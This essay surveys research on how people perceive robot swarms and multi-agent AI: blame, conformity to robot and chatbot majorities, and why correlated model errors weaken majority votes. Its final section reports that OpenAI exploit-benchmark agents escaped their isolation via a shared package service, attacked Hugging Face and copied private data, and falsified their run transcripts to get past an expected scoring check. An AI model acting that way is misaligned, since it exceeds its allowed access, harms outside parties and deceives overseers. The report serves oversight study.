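- Fraune, Kawakami and colleagues (2015), in *Three's company, or a crowd?*, sent robots into university cafeterias in Japan and the United States. People interacted more with groups than with single robots but liked both about equally. They rated a single sociable robot more positively than a group of sociable ones, but preferred a group when the robots behaved in a purely functional way.
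- Fraune, Nishiwaki and colleagues (2017), in *Threatening Flocks and Mindful Snowflakes*, compared single robots, varied groups and uniform groups. People in both countries viewed uniform groups more negatively than single robots and found them more threatening than varied groups. They attributed more mind to varied groups than to single robots, and were more willing to interact with them.
- Fraune, Oisted and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of robot-human versus robot-robot behavior and entitativity on anthropomorphism*, showed videos of robots to 630 people and had another 71 sort boxes in a team with two robots. In these cooperative settings, people responded more positively to robots that they saw as a more cohesive group.

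The last two results can both be right, because a close-knit team reassures people on its side and worries everyone else. But the 2020 result depends on how cohesive people thought the robots were, and people may have been more likely to see robots they already liked as a team.

This matters for swarms because their supervisors and the people below see the same motion from different positions. In experiments by Nam and colleagues, operators trusted a swarm more when its members' headings were aligned, but that alignment might look menacing to someone walking underneath.

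Bera, Randhavane and colleagues (2018), in *The Socially Invisible Robot*, tried to link such feelings to particular features of motion. They showed 100 people pairs of online videos, each with three simulated robots. One video used standard settings, and the other had one setting at its minimum or maximum. Participants used a scale from −2 to +2 to say which robots seemed friendlier or creepier, and which made them feel more comfortable or more unnerved. The researchers fitted a formula to the answers. The table shows how much each predicted rating changes when a setting goes from its lowest value to its highest.

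| Setting raised | Friendly | Creepy | Comfortable | Unnerving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at which robots react to neighbours | −0.89 | +0.56 | −0.53 | +0.60 |
| Personal space around each robot | −0.53 | +0.57 | −0.61 | +0.85 |
| Speed | −1.10 | +0.88 | −1.07 | +0.46 |
| Group cohesion | −0.86 | −0.13 | −0.46 | +0.18 |

People found more cohesive robots less friendly and less comfortable to be around, as the theory predicts, but also very slightly less creepy. They rated robots that kept more personal space worse on all four questions, although the theory predicts that robots further apart should be less unsettling because they look less like a unit. Speed, which isn't one of the three cues, had the largest effect on friendliness and comfort.

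The researchers used the four feelings to measure entitativity but didn't ask people how much the robots looked like a group. Fast robots may simply be alarming, whether or not people see them as a group. The formula is based on only eight averaged comparisons, so it is better evidence that motion affects people's feelings than that entitativity causes the effect. The later study of walking groups, with 212 participants, used the same four feelings, so its results are open to the same doubt.

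Bera and colleagues wanted to help surveillance robots pass through a crowd without attracting attention by making them look less like a group. Their work is a good reason not to treat robots' appearance as evidence of independence, because three robots moving at different speeds and in different directions could still be sharing all their sensor data.

### Two lamps and a plot

People can see a conspiracy between just two machines. In *Scammed By Robots*, Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel (2025) had 48 people bet chocolate coins on which of three shuffled cards was the ace. One robot that looked like a desk lamp, the "Dealer", appeared to shuffle the cards and played against the participant. A second lamp-like robot, the "Advisor", recommended a card. For half the participants, the Advisor was right in all ten rounds. For the other half, it was right nine times and then wrong in a final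 double-or-nothing round, so they lost all their winnings.

The interviewers asked general questions and didn't mention cheating. Among the 24 people who got the wrong tip, 18 talked about the robots' intentions. Sixteen said the robots had worked together to deceive them, and only two thought the Advisor had made a mistake. "It was their plan all along," one said. Nobody in the other group brought up the robots' intentions. People who got the wrong tip also had more negative attitudes toward robots in general, a spillover like the one Manoli and colleagues found with chatbots.

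The experiment strongly encouraged this reading. After the wrong tip, the two robots turned towards each other and made the cheerful movement they used for a win. A wrong tip without the celebration might have looked like an error, but no participant saw that version. The comparison group also never lost their winnings, so disappointment may explain some of the bad feeling.

People who got the wrong tip placed the two robots closer together in a diagram of the relationships. The researchers report this difference as significant, but it falls slightly short of significance on the usual two-sided test. The interviews are stronger evidence that people saw a plot.

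The participants weren't entirely wrong, because there was a plan to make them lose, though it was the researchers' plan rather than the robots'. The wrong tip and the celebration were scripted, and a researcher operated the robots from outside the room.

### Kindness from a timer

People judge one another largely by warmth (good intentions) and competence (ability). In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, Miyauchi, Groß and Chen tested whether people judge swarms in the same way. They simulated ten small robots that had to find a hidden target area and all get inside it. A robot that found the target, or received its location from a neighbour, kept exploring for a set time while broadcasting the location to nearby robots, then headed for the target.

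The researchers varied the robots' speed, the distance they kept from one another and how long they broadcast, which made 125 different teams. Ninety people recruited online each watched 15 teams and rated them from 1 to 7.

Longer broadcasts made a team seem warmer. In the fitted model, teams that broadcast for 16 seconds scored about 0.7 points higher on warmth than teams that didn't broadcast. Wider spacing made teams seem more competent, with ratings about 0.6 points higher at the largest distance (36 cm) than at the smallest (4 cm). Speed had no significant effect on either rating.

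Participants often said a swarm seemed warm because its robots were helping. One mentioned robots "not going to the target straight away and moving around to share". A timer controlled how long the robots shared the target's location, so a designer could make the swarm seem warmer by changing one number. Participants were right that this sharing helps other robots find the target, but a swarm that shared the location of the wrong target for 16 seconds would presumably seem just as warm.

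Miyauchi and colleagues also used warmth, competence and completion time to predict which teams people preferred. On a common scale, the weights were 0.92 for competence, 0.74 for warmth and only 0.12 for completion time, even though completion times ranged from 13 to 103 seconds. They conclude that social perception influences preference more than performance does.

This probably exaggerates the difference. The same person gave all three ratings of a team within moments, so a general liking for the team would raise all three, but it would not affect completion time, which was measured with a clock. And if people preferred a fast team because its speed made it look competent, that preference would appear in the model as an effect of competence rather than performance.

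In a second experiment, 16 people in a laboratory each steered one of the ten robots for 20 rounds. They earned 50 pence each round when the whole team reached the target within a minute. The researchers chose the teams using the first group's ratings. Participants gave the teams chosen as warm and competent an average of 5.0 for warmth and 5.9 for competence, and gave those chosen as cold and competent 3.9 and 5.1. The broad pattern therefore held for people who were part of the team.

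These participants rated the warm and competent teams lower than the observers had, and the cold and incompetent teams higher. Miyauchi and colleagues attribute the shift to taking part, but some of it was probably chance. The researchers had aimed for at least ten observers per team, and a very high average from so few people is usually partly luck. New raters would tend to score such a team lower even if they had only watched it.

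### One program, three characters

Artists and engineers sometimes design a swarm's motion to express something. *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which what an audience sees can differ from the design. The reality gap is the difference between the swarm's simulated motion and the motion of the real robots. The perceptual gap is the difference between how the real group is organised and how an observer thinks it is organised.

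Three kinds of robot performed on stage for the public, and all three ran some of the same programs. In one, called Fireworks, the robots repeatedly gather and scatter.

| | Sushis | CrazyCognies | Doodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 2 cm, on a table | 30 cm, flying in a cage | Human-scale, with a mechanical arm |
| Usual number on stage | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| One Fireworks cycle | 12.0 seconds | 26.9 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
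| What audiences compared them to | Ants, cells, schools of fish | Insects, birds, jellyfish, military technology | Dancers, swans, giraffes, aggressive machines |

The reality gap in timing arose because the robots ran the program at different speeds. A Fireworks cycle took about 158 program steps on both the Doodies and the CrazyCognies. But the Doodies ran 21 steps a second and the CrazyCognies only 5.9, so the same cycle took more than three times as long in the air. The robots still gathered and scattered as designed, but a burst every eight seconds could easily make a different impression from a slow swell every 27 seconds.

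After three of the performances, 54 spectators filled in questionnaires. They found the Sushis more sympathetic and less hostile than the other robots, and could more easily find meaning in the Sushis' movements. The odds of a higher rating for meaning were about four times as great for the Sushis as for either of the others. In their own words, spectators described the Sushis as cooperating and helping one another, and the Doodies as graceful but also as intruding on, confronting and even dominating the human performers.

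The three swarms shared programs but differed in their bodies, number, sound, coverings, staging and distance from the audience. Imran and colleagues say that they can't separate these causes, so we can't conclude that the bodies gave each swarm its character. A group of six human-sized robots with arms might seem threatening whatever program it ran.

The researchers also conclude that finding meaning in motion is different from liking it. This is surely true in principle, because a person can clearly see a threat and dislike it. But the Sushis were rated higher on both, so the evidence for the difference comes mainly from what people wrote about the Doodies.

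The questionnaire didn't measure the perceptual gap directly either. It asked whether people could find meaning in the movement. A direct test would ask what they thought the robots were doing in relation to one another and compare their answers with the program, as Capelli and colleagues did in virtual reality. A spectator who saw the Sushis as a community of ants helping each other may have found a lot of meaning in their movement without realizing that they were keeping a set distance apart.

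### Four things "it wants to" can mean

Twelve drones are searching a moor for lost walkers. Each follows three rules: fly towards anything warm, stop four metres from it, and keep away from other drones. A hiker who isn't lost sits down to eat lunch. The drones arrive, stop four metres away and spread out into an even ring, about two metres apart. When the hiker walks on, the ring moves too, because the drones behind follow the warmth and those in front back away to keep their distance. None of the three rules mentions surrounding anyone, but the hiker phones a friend and says that the drones want to do it.

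This could mean that each drone wants to surround the hiker, which is false. Nothing in a drone's program refers to a ring, and a drone on its own would only hover four metres away. At most, each drone has the goal of getting near warm things.

It could also mean that *the group wants to*, even though no member does. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can have such a purpose. In their account, an agent represents how things are, has a motivation about how things should be, and can act to make things the way they should be. A simple robot that sets fallen cylinders upright can qualify, and so can an organised group such as a company or a court.

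When a group votes, its view can differ from its members' views. Suppose three drones must call for help if a shape on the ground is a person and hurt. The first drone classifies the shape as a hurt person, the second as an unhurt person, and the third as a hurt animal. Two of the three classify it as a person and two classify it as hurt, but only the first would call for help. If the group decides by combining its majority answers, it will call. The decision then belongs to the group in a real sense, because most of its members would have decided otherwise.

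The ring on the moor has no such procedure, but it does correct itself. If one drone leaves, the others spread out and close the gap, which looks like a group trying to keep the hiker in. A better test is for the hiker to walk straight at the drones. A group whose purpose was to surround the hiker would try to hold the ring in place, or at least slow the hiker down. These drones back away, so the hiker can go anywhere. Closing the gap is weak evidence of a group purpose, since a marble in a bowl also returns to the middle after a push.

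A third possibility is that *the designer wanted the drones to surround people*. In this example, the designer wanted to find lost walkers and never thought about rings. But another designer might choose the same three rules because they produce a ring, perhaps to keep trespassers in view. The hiker would see the same behavior in both cases, so watching the drones can't show whether the designer intended the ring, though design documents and test records might. It would also matter if the first designer saw the ring in a test and decided to keep it.

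Finally, the hiker might mean that *the drones behave as if they wanted to*, so thinking of them this way helps predict what they will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. A person playing against a chess computer does better to ask what it is trying to achieve than to trace its circuits. Similarly, "they want to stay close to me" correctly predicts that the ring will follow the hiker, while "they want to trap me" wrongly predicts that the drones will block the path. The stance can therefore favor one purpose over another, even when both fit what the hiker has seen so far.

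Dennett would object to "merely" in "it merely predicts well", because he thought that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being predictable in this way, reliably and across many situations. If he is right, a swarm that the stance predicts well enough has a purpose, and the last meaning becomes the same as the second. His critics reply that a system's inner workings matter as well as its behaviour. In the case of the ring, "They want to trap me" is wrong on both views, because it fails as a prediction and nothing inside the drones or their communication supports it.

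The meaning the hiker chooses affects what to do next. Someone who only needs to get past the drones can use whatever description predicts them best. An engineer who wants to stop the drones from forming rings has to change their rules, since there is no plan to delete. Someone who wants an apology needs to know what the designer intended or could have foreseen.

### Blame when nobody meant it

Suppose the hiker backs away from the drones, trips and breaks an ankle. Neither the drones nor the designer intended any harm. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) uses a model by Malle and colleagues in which blame for unintentional harm depends on whether whoever caused it had an obligation to prevent it and was able to. The drones had no obligations, so by this model blame should fall on people. The supervisor may be to blame if the display showed the ring in time to call the drones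 off, and the designer may be to blame if an ordinary test with a warm dummy would have shown the drones forming a ring.

People sometimes blame machines for what they do. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) compared blame for a human, a company and a robot that had done the same thing. People blamed the company about as much as the human, but when harm resulted, they blamed the robot less than either. This finding is hard to extend to a swarm, which is a group like the company but consists of robots. The comparison with the company may also be misleading, because a company includes people who could have acted differently.

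People who blame a machine may mean several things. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) describes experiments in which people gave similar blame to a self-driving car, its company and its programmer. It suggests that blaming the car may be a way of blaming the people it represents. Or people may mean only that the car caused the harm, as they might blame a forest fire for driving residents from their homes. A questionnaire about the drones could therefore record a lot of "blame" from people who think no drone did anything wrong.

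Who carries out the act also affects whom people blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a hacking scenario in which the human and the AI swapped roles. When the AI had a medium degree of autonomy, people put more blame on whichever did the hacking. In the ring, all twelve drones carried out the act together, and removing any one would have made little difference. People might blame the whole swarm or look for a person behind it.

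How a group presents itself may influence that choice. In *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026), two artificial agents called Ping and Pong operated one robot, with 12 participants in each condition. When the agents divided the robot's body between them, eight of the 12 blamed Pong alone for mistakes in a sorting task. When they shared the body, eight of the 12 blamed both. The pattern was similar in a second task but not statistically significant. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that people might blame a swarm as a whole if they see it as one unit, and look for a single drone to blame if the display names each drone.

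None of these experiments used a swarm or a harm that arose only from interaction between machines. A direct test could show people the broken ankle and vary whether one drone caused it by malfunctioning or all twelve caused it by working as designed. It could also vary whether the designer had seen the ring before. If people reason as Malle's model describes, the designer's knowledge should have a large effect.

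*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) discusses the concern that AI systems could shield the people who build and deploy them from blame they deserve. A swarm might do this especially well, since a company could truthfully say that nobody programmed it to form a ring. On the other hand, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes too much of the blame. *Who is responsible?* (2025) reports that people also tend to hold fewer people responsible for bad events than for good ones. The supervisor of a swarm is often the only person visible, and people may blame them for a pattern that the display never showed.

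## Agreement among machines as a reason for trust

Ten drones searching a moor all mark the same orange shape as a jacket. If the drones' errors are independent, ten matching marks are much better evidence than one. But if all ten run the same image classifier, and it confuses orange lichen with fabric, the other nine marks add almost nothing to the first. The supervisor can't tell from the marks alone which case applies.

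### Persuaded or going along

People can adopt a group's answer because they take it as evidence (informational conformity) or because they don't want to stand out (normative conformity). Only informational conformity involves trusting the group's judgement.

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People working alone almost never got this wrong. After a group of actors had all named the same wrong line, people repeated the mistake about a third of the time. The right answer was obvious, so most who did this were probably agreeing with the group without believing it.

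Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated this test with robots. Of 60 adults, 20 answered alone, 20 after three people and 20 after three small humanoid robots. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the three people or robots all gave the same wrong answer. The human group made adults significantly less accurate, but the robots did not.

Robots did sway children. Among 43 children aged seven to nine, those who answered after the robots did worse in the 12 misleading rounds than those who answered alone. About 74% of their mistakes in those rounds matched the robots' answer, compared with about half expected by chance. The children who answered after the robots did no worse in the other six rounds, so the robots weren't simply distracting them. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have been deferring to the adult who ran the test rather than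 to the robots.

In *Humans Conform to Robots* (2018), Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues had 30 people each play a game with three small robots. Players chose which of six picture cards best matched a word such as "irony", a question with no obvious answer. Half of the people then saw how many players had picked each card, and everyone could change their choice before learning the correct one. In six of the 20 rounds, all three robots picked the same reasonable card, which differed from the person's. People who saw this switched to the robots' card 29% of the time, while people who couldn't see the robots' choices changed their answer 6% of the time.

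Most of this switching looks like persuasion. When asked why they had switched, 69% of the people who saw the robots' choices mentioned the robots' intelligence or the strength of a majority, and none mentioned peer pressure. Nobody switched in the one round where every participant had chosen the same card. People who switched and then learned that the robots were wrong switched again in the next such round 29% of the time, compared with 55% when the robots had been right. These percentages come from only about 26 switches, but they fit a loss of trust better than a fear of standing out.

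Still, people who saw the robots' choices also reported more pressure, and those who reported more pressure switched more often. To separate persuasion from pressure, Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues had 63 people play in versions of the game that differed in how much they learned about the robots' answers and whether they knew they were in the minority (*A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, 2021). People conformed more when they had more information and when they knew they were outnumbered, so the robots both persuaded and pressured them.

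Vollmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which four robots failed to influence adults even on ambiguous questions, so ambiguity alone is not always enough. People probably also need some reason to think the robots are good at the task. Whether adults resist pressure from robots is still unsettled. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *Adults still can't resist* that a robot can induce normative conformity when robots are a minority in a human group.

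### Several advisers with one opinion

AI agents can put pressure on people even when the agents have no bodies. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. Everyone heard the same arguments in the same order, and only the number of chatbots presenting them differed. When the chatbots disagreed with participants, people who talked to three chatbots moved 0.51 points towards the chatbots' opinion on a six-point scale, while people who talked to one moved 0.16 points away. Five chatbots were not significantly more persuasive than one, perhaps because people resisted what felt like coercion.

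The share of people who said they had felt pressure rose from 3% with one chatbot to 12% with three and 20% with five. But people's ratings of how much they had relied on the chatbots for information did not rise significantly. Song and colleagues conclude that people felt pressure to agree without thinking that agreement made the opinion more accurate. Participants with five chatbots were about seven years younger on average, and the younger people in that group tended to report more pressure, so age may explain part of the increase.

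*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) disputes that conclusion. In its main experiment, 260 people each made 50 predictions about strangers' incomes, reoffending or interest in a second date. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time. The table shows how often people who had disagreed with the majority of a five-adviser panel switched to the majority's answer.

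| Task | All five agreed | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

People used agreement, at least in part, as a sign of accuracy. The two studies are compatible because one concerned income, which has a right answer, and the other concerned the merits of self-driving cars, which are partly a matter of values. In two of the three tasks, people were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five advisers brought no further gain.

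Unanimity also made people abandon correct answers. When all three advisers on a panel were wrong about someone's income, people who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one of the three dissented. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

People are more likely to follow a machine's advice when its assessments agree, even if agreement doesn't make the advice more likely to be right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system. Some also saw the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these two assessments agreed. Seeing the assessments made people follow correct advice more often (75% against 70%)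 but reject wrong advice less often (36% against 42%). Both effects appeared only when the two assessments agreed.

The participants had reason to trust agreement, because agreement between different kinds of evidence is usually informative. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams that revised their guesses followed "AI agreement" in 54.8% of cases, and those answers were always right. But people can't tell from agreement alone whether it is informative, and they may not find out later. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that, without feedback, people were as likely to be persuaded by a model that had been wrong four times in a row as by one that had been right. The card players, by contrast, lost trust in the robots because the game showed them the correct card every round.

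### When a majority beats one adviser

The case for trusting a majority goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each adviser is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

*P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³*

Subtracting *p* gives the majority's advantage over a single adviser:

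*3p² − 2p³ − p = p(2p − 1)(1 − p)*

This is positive only when *p* is above one half and below 1. The same condition holds for larger panels with an odd number of advisers, and increasing the panel's size magnifies any advantage or disadvantage.

| Independent advisers | Majority right, each adviser right 70% of the time | Majority right, each adviser right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
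| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

The size of the majority is evidence too. If each adviser is right with probability *p*, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, a majority that leads by *m* votes is right with probability *1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m)*. For advisers that are right 70% of the time, this gives about 99% for a vote of five to nothing, 93% for four to one and 70% for three to two. The people in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment were therefore right to follow larger majorities more. They may have followed split panels too little, since their own first answers were right only 64% of the time. But the formula assumes that the advisers' errors are independent, and these probably were not, because the advisers had learned from the same 500 cases.

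Independent advisers should also disagree quite often, so a supervisor would be mistaken to see a few dissenters as a sign of trouble. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that if 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will dissent about 61% of the time.

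### A thousand agents and three opinions

Shared errors can make a large group worth very little more than a small one. Suppose *n* agents each estimate a quantity, such as the distance to a lost walker. Each agent's error has variance *v*, and the errors of any two agents have correlation *r*. To get the variance of the average error, add up the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances and divide by *n*²:

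*[nv + n(n − 1)rv] ÷ n² = v[1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n*

The average of *k* independent agents would have variance *v ÷ k*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that would do as well:

*k = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]*

With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.3, this is 1,000 ÷ 300.7, or about 3.3.

| Correlation between errors | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
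| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The number of effective opinions cannot exceed *1 ÷ r*, where *r* is the correlation between agents, however many agents there are. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 100 agents to 1,000 barely increases that number, while reducing the correlation to 0.1 triples it.

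The formula is exact for averages but gives only a rough estimate for votes. In two invented groups of 1,001 agents, each agent is right 70% of the time and the correlation between errors is about 0.3.

- In a group with a shared source, all the agents repeat one common answer to 30% of the questions, and that answer is right 70% of the time. They answer the other questions independently. The majority is right 91% of the time.
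- In a group with shared blind spots, half the questions are easy and each agent gets them right 95% of the time. The other half are misleading and each agent gets them right 45% of the time. The majority is right on nearly all the easy questions and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so it is right only 50% of the time, which is worse than a single agent.

In the group with a shared source, a unanimous answer is less reliable than a split one. If the agents split 70 to 30, they are answering independently, so the majority is almost certainly right. When all 1,001 agree, they are repeating the common answer, which is wrong 30% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often a panel splits with how often independent advisers would. If the panel splits too rarely, even after allowing for easy questions and differences in ability, its members probably share errors.

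Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that language models' wrong answers were systematically correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. If they picked at random among three wrong options, they would match a third of the time. The paper found that errors were correlated, and substantially more so among models that were accurate or that shared a developer or base architecture. A panel of accurate models may therefore be less reliable than their individual scores suggest.

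Sasahara and colleagues also cite measurements in which pairs of leading models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 38% of multiple-choice questions. That range doesn't show how often they were wrong together, because two models can agree by both being right. They also cite a 2026 paper by Kohli whose title, "Nine judges, two effective votes", is its result. By the formula above, that would mean a correlation of about 0.44.

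Published rates for copies of one model are harder to find, but the correlation is probably higher, because copies share everything that models from one developer share and more. When copies get the same prompt and choose their words partly at random, their answers to that prompt are independent draws with the same chance of being right. Across many questions, though, the same ones are difficult for every copy, as in the group with shared blind spots. If the random choice is switched off and every copy gives the same answer, the correlation is 1 and a thousand copies provide no more evidence than one. Giving copies different files or tools could lower the correlation if the extra information is relevant to the question.

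### Models that follow their own kind

In a deployment with many instances, agents can often read one another's answers before giving their own. This makes their agreement even harder to interpret than when they answer separately.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested how models respond to a wrong majority. They gave 12 models with downloadable weights questions from nine sets of tasks, along with the same scripted wrong answer from seven supposed peers. A model counted as conforming if it switched from the answer it had given alone to the peers' answer. The researchers also told some models which group they and their peers belonged to. The groups were AIs and humans, different families of models, or just "Blue" and "Green".

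| Wrong majority | Conformity, answering at once | Conformity, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| No group mentioned | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| From the model's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| From another group | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The models conformed more to their own group, even when only a colour defined the group. The comparison between model families is the most relevant to groups of copies of one model. A majority from the model's own family raised conformity to 16.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant. It became significant when the researchers excluded one small model that behaved unusually, though excluding a model after seeing the results weakens the evidence. A majority from a different family significantly lowered conformity, to 6.9%.

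A lone peer with the correct answer didn't reduce conformity among the models as it does among people. In Asch's experiments, one ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Among the models, a correct ally from the same group as the wrong majority made little difference. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from another, conformity rose to 21.4%.

These effects are modest, and the peers were only lines of text in a prompt. Reasoning before answering halved the basic rate of conformity and made most of the group effects too small to detect, so newer models that routinely reason would probably conform less on questions like these. Even so, Soffer and colleagues are right to advise collecting each agent's answer before it sees the others', because this takes little effort and preserves evidence that nobody can recover once the agents have talked.

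### What a discussion can add

One could object that counting votes defeats the purpose of having agents work together, because it gives every answer equal weight even when one member knows more and could inform the rest. If 49 copies of a model guess that a server failed because of its network, and one copy has seen in the error log that the disk failed, a vote gives the wrong answer, but a discussion could give the right one. Juries and research teams talk for this reason, and people don't usually trust their conclusions less because the members influenced one another.

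This objection is sound when information changes the members' minds, but agents can also come to agree without it. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which language models settled on a common name for something just by learning from one another's outputs. They also cite a study in which a simulated consensus led models to give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly alone. In that study, a peer who argued for the correct answer reduced these errors. The allies in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues gave only an answer, so the peer's argument, rather than the mere presence of a dissenter, may have reduced the errors.

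The 50 copies in the server case could reach agreement in different ways. In one version, the copy that read the log posts the relevant lines, several others run their own disk tests, and the whole group concludes that the disk failed. In another, a few copies write that most of the group suspects the disk, and the rest adopt that view. All 50 copies agree in both versions. In the first, the supervisor has good reason to believe the conclusion, but that reason is the log and the tests, not the number of copies that agree. If the log came from the wrong server and the tests ran on that server too, all 50 copies are wrong.

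In simulated drone swarms that chose new bases the way honeybees choose nests, scouts recruited other drones to support a site. Each recruit adds evidence if it inspects the site itself, but if recruits only copy the scout, 60 drones may support a site that only one of them has visited.

To tell informed agreement from copying, a supervisor would need to know:

- what each agent answered before it saw any other agent's answer
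- what each agent had looked at for itself, and whether several were relying on the same file or sensor
- which message came before each change of mind, and whether it contained something checkable or only reported what others thought
- how often the group has been unanimously wrong on similar questions with known answers

Agents' explanations can't replace this record, because an agent that has followed the crowd may still give a plausible reason for its answer. A better check is to give the evidence, without the group's conclusion, to a different model or a person who took no part in the discussion. This check matters most when agents have begun to share a project as well as an answer, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. If the supervisor has only the final count, it is safer to treat the group's answer as one opinion.

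## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

OpenAI tests how well its models can exploit flaws in software. In July 2026 it was running a set of these tests called ExploitGym, in which each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own isolated virtual computer, and did not intend them to contact each other.

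The agents became a many-instance deployment by finding that they could all write to Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. Late on July 8, an agent that later named itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its assigned flaw could not reveal the flag. It had noticed other agents using Artifactory, so it created a folder there whose name was a request for help. Other agents found the folder and replied in the same way.

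Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what followed on behalf of two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had by then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

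Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data. Many also tried to alter the records of their own runs, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contain small falsified passages.

The agents did all this because they wrongly believed that OpenAI would check whether they had used the intended flaw, and they expected to fail that check. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, and within hours agents on the board had worked out how to produce it for any task. The belief came from the ExploitGym paper, which describes the second check. Hundreds of agents shared this belief, but they all relied on the same paper, so their agreement was little better evidence than one agent's reading. They also could not easily test the belief, since submitting an answer ended an agent's run.

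The board did better with questions its members could check. When some virtual computers restarted unexpectedly, one agent blamed a shortage of memory. Others reported restarts with plenty of memory free, and the theory lost support.

### Who was in charge

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same impossible task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer before its run ended. It took over the first agent's notes, adopted the PHASEONE name and began giving out work, though nobody had appointed a leader. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this second PHASEONE sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, with its share falling from about 20% on July 9 to 5% by July 11. These figures are uncertain because they compare assignment counts made in two different ways.

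Its influence extended beyond the agents it messaged, because agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, but most agents probably never worked for it, even indirectly.

Other agents, including JAN183411 and LILY, coordinated the attack on Hugging Face and gave each participant a part of the job. The second PHASEONE sent some assignments, hoping that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its own task, and seemed to lose interest when it turned out they weren't. An agent that led one project could have only a minor role in the next.

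At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because an outside process ended their runs. This was close to the test of silencing the leaders, since all eleven agents that an AI analyst had ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, which suggests that the coordinators mattered. But many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, and the attack had found little of use about the scorer, so the loss of leaders may not have been the main cause. By July 13 another agent, CDA23, was coordinating a new effort, so the group could evidently produce new leaders, though not within minutes.

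Agents also made rules for sharing equipment. They wrote "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone and "VETO" to block a plan. Some files had an owner, and only the owner was allowed to change them. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't answer. A teammate had a copy but hesitated, writing "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It looked at how another member had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

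The rules often failed. An agent with a riskier proposal allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when none came. Another complained that a peer had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking a queue. Nobody could enforce a hold, so the rules worked only when agents chose to follow them.

Nobody could be sure who had posted a message. On July 13 an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name after confusing their handles. Several agents then began attaching cryptographic signatures to their messages, which let readers check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

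The group was nothing like a flock, but it was looser than a team under a lead agent, because agents could ignore orders and several leaders usually gave orders at once. A supervisor who found the second PHASEONE on July 9 and stopped it would have removed the busiest coordinator but left most of the assignments untouched.

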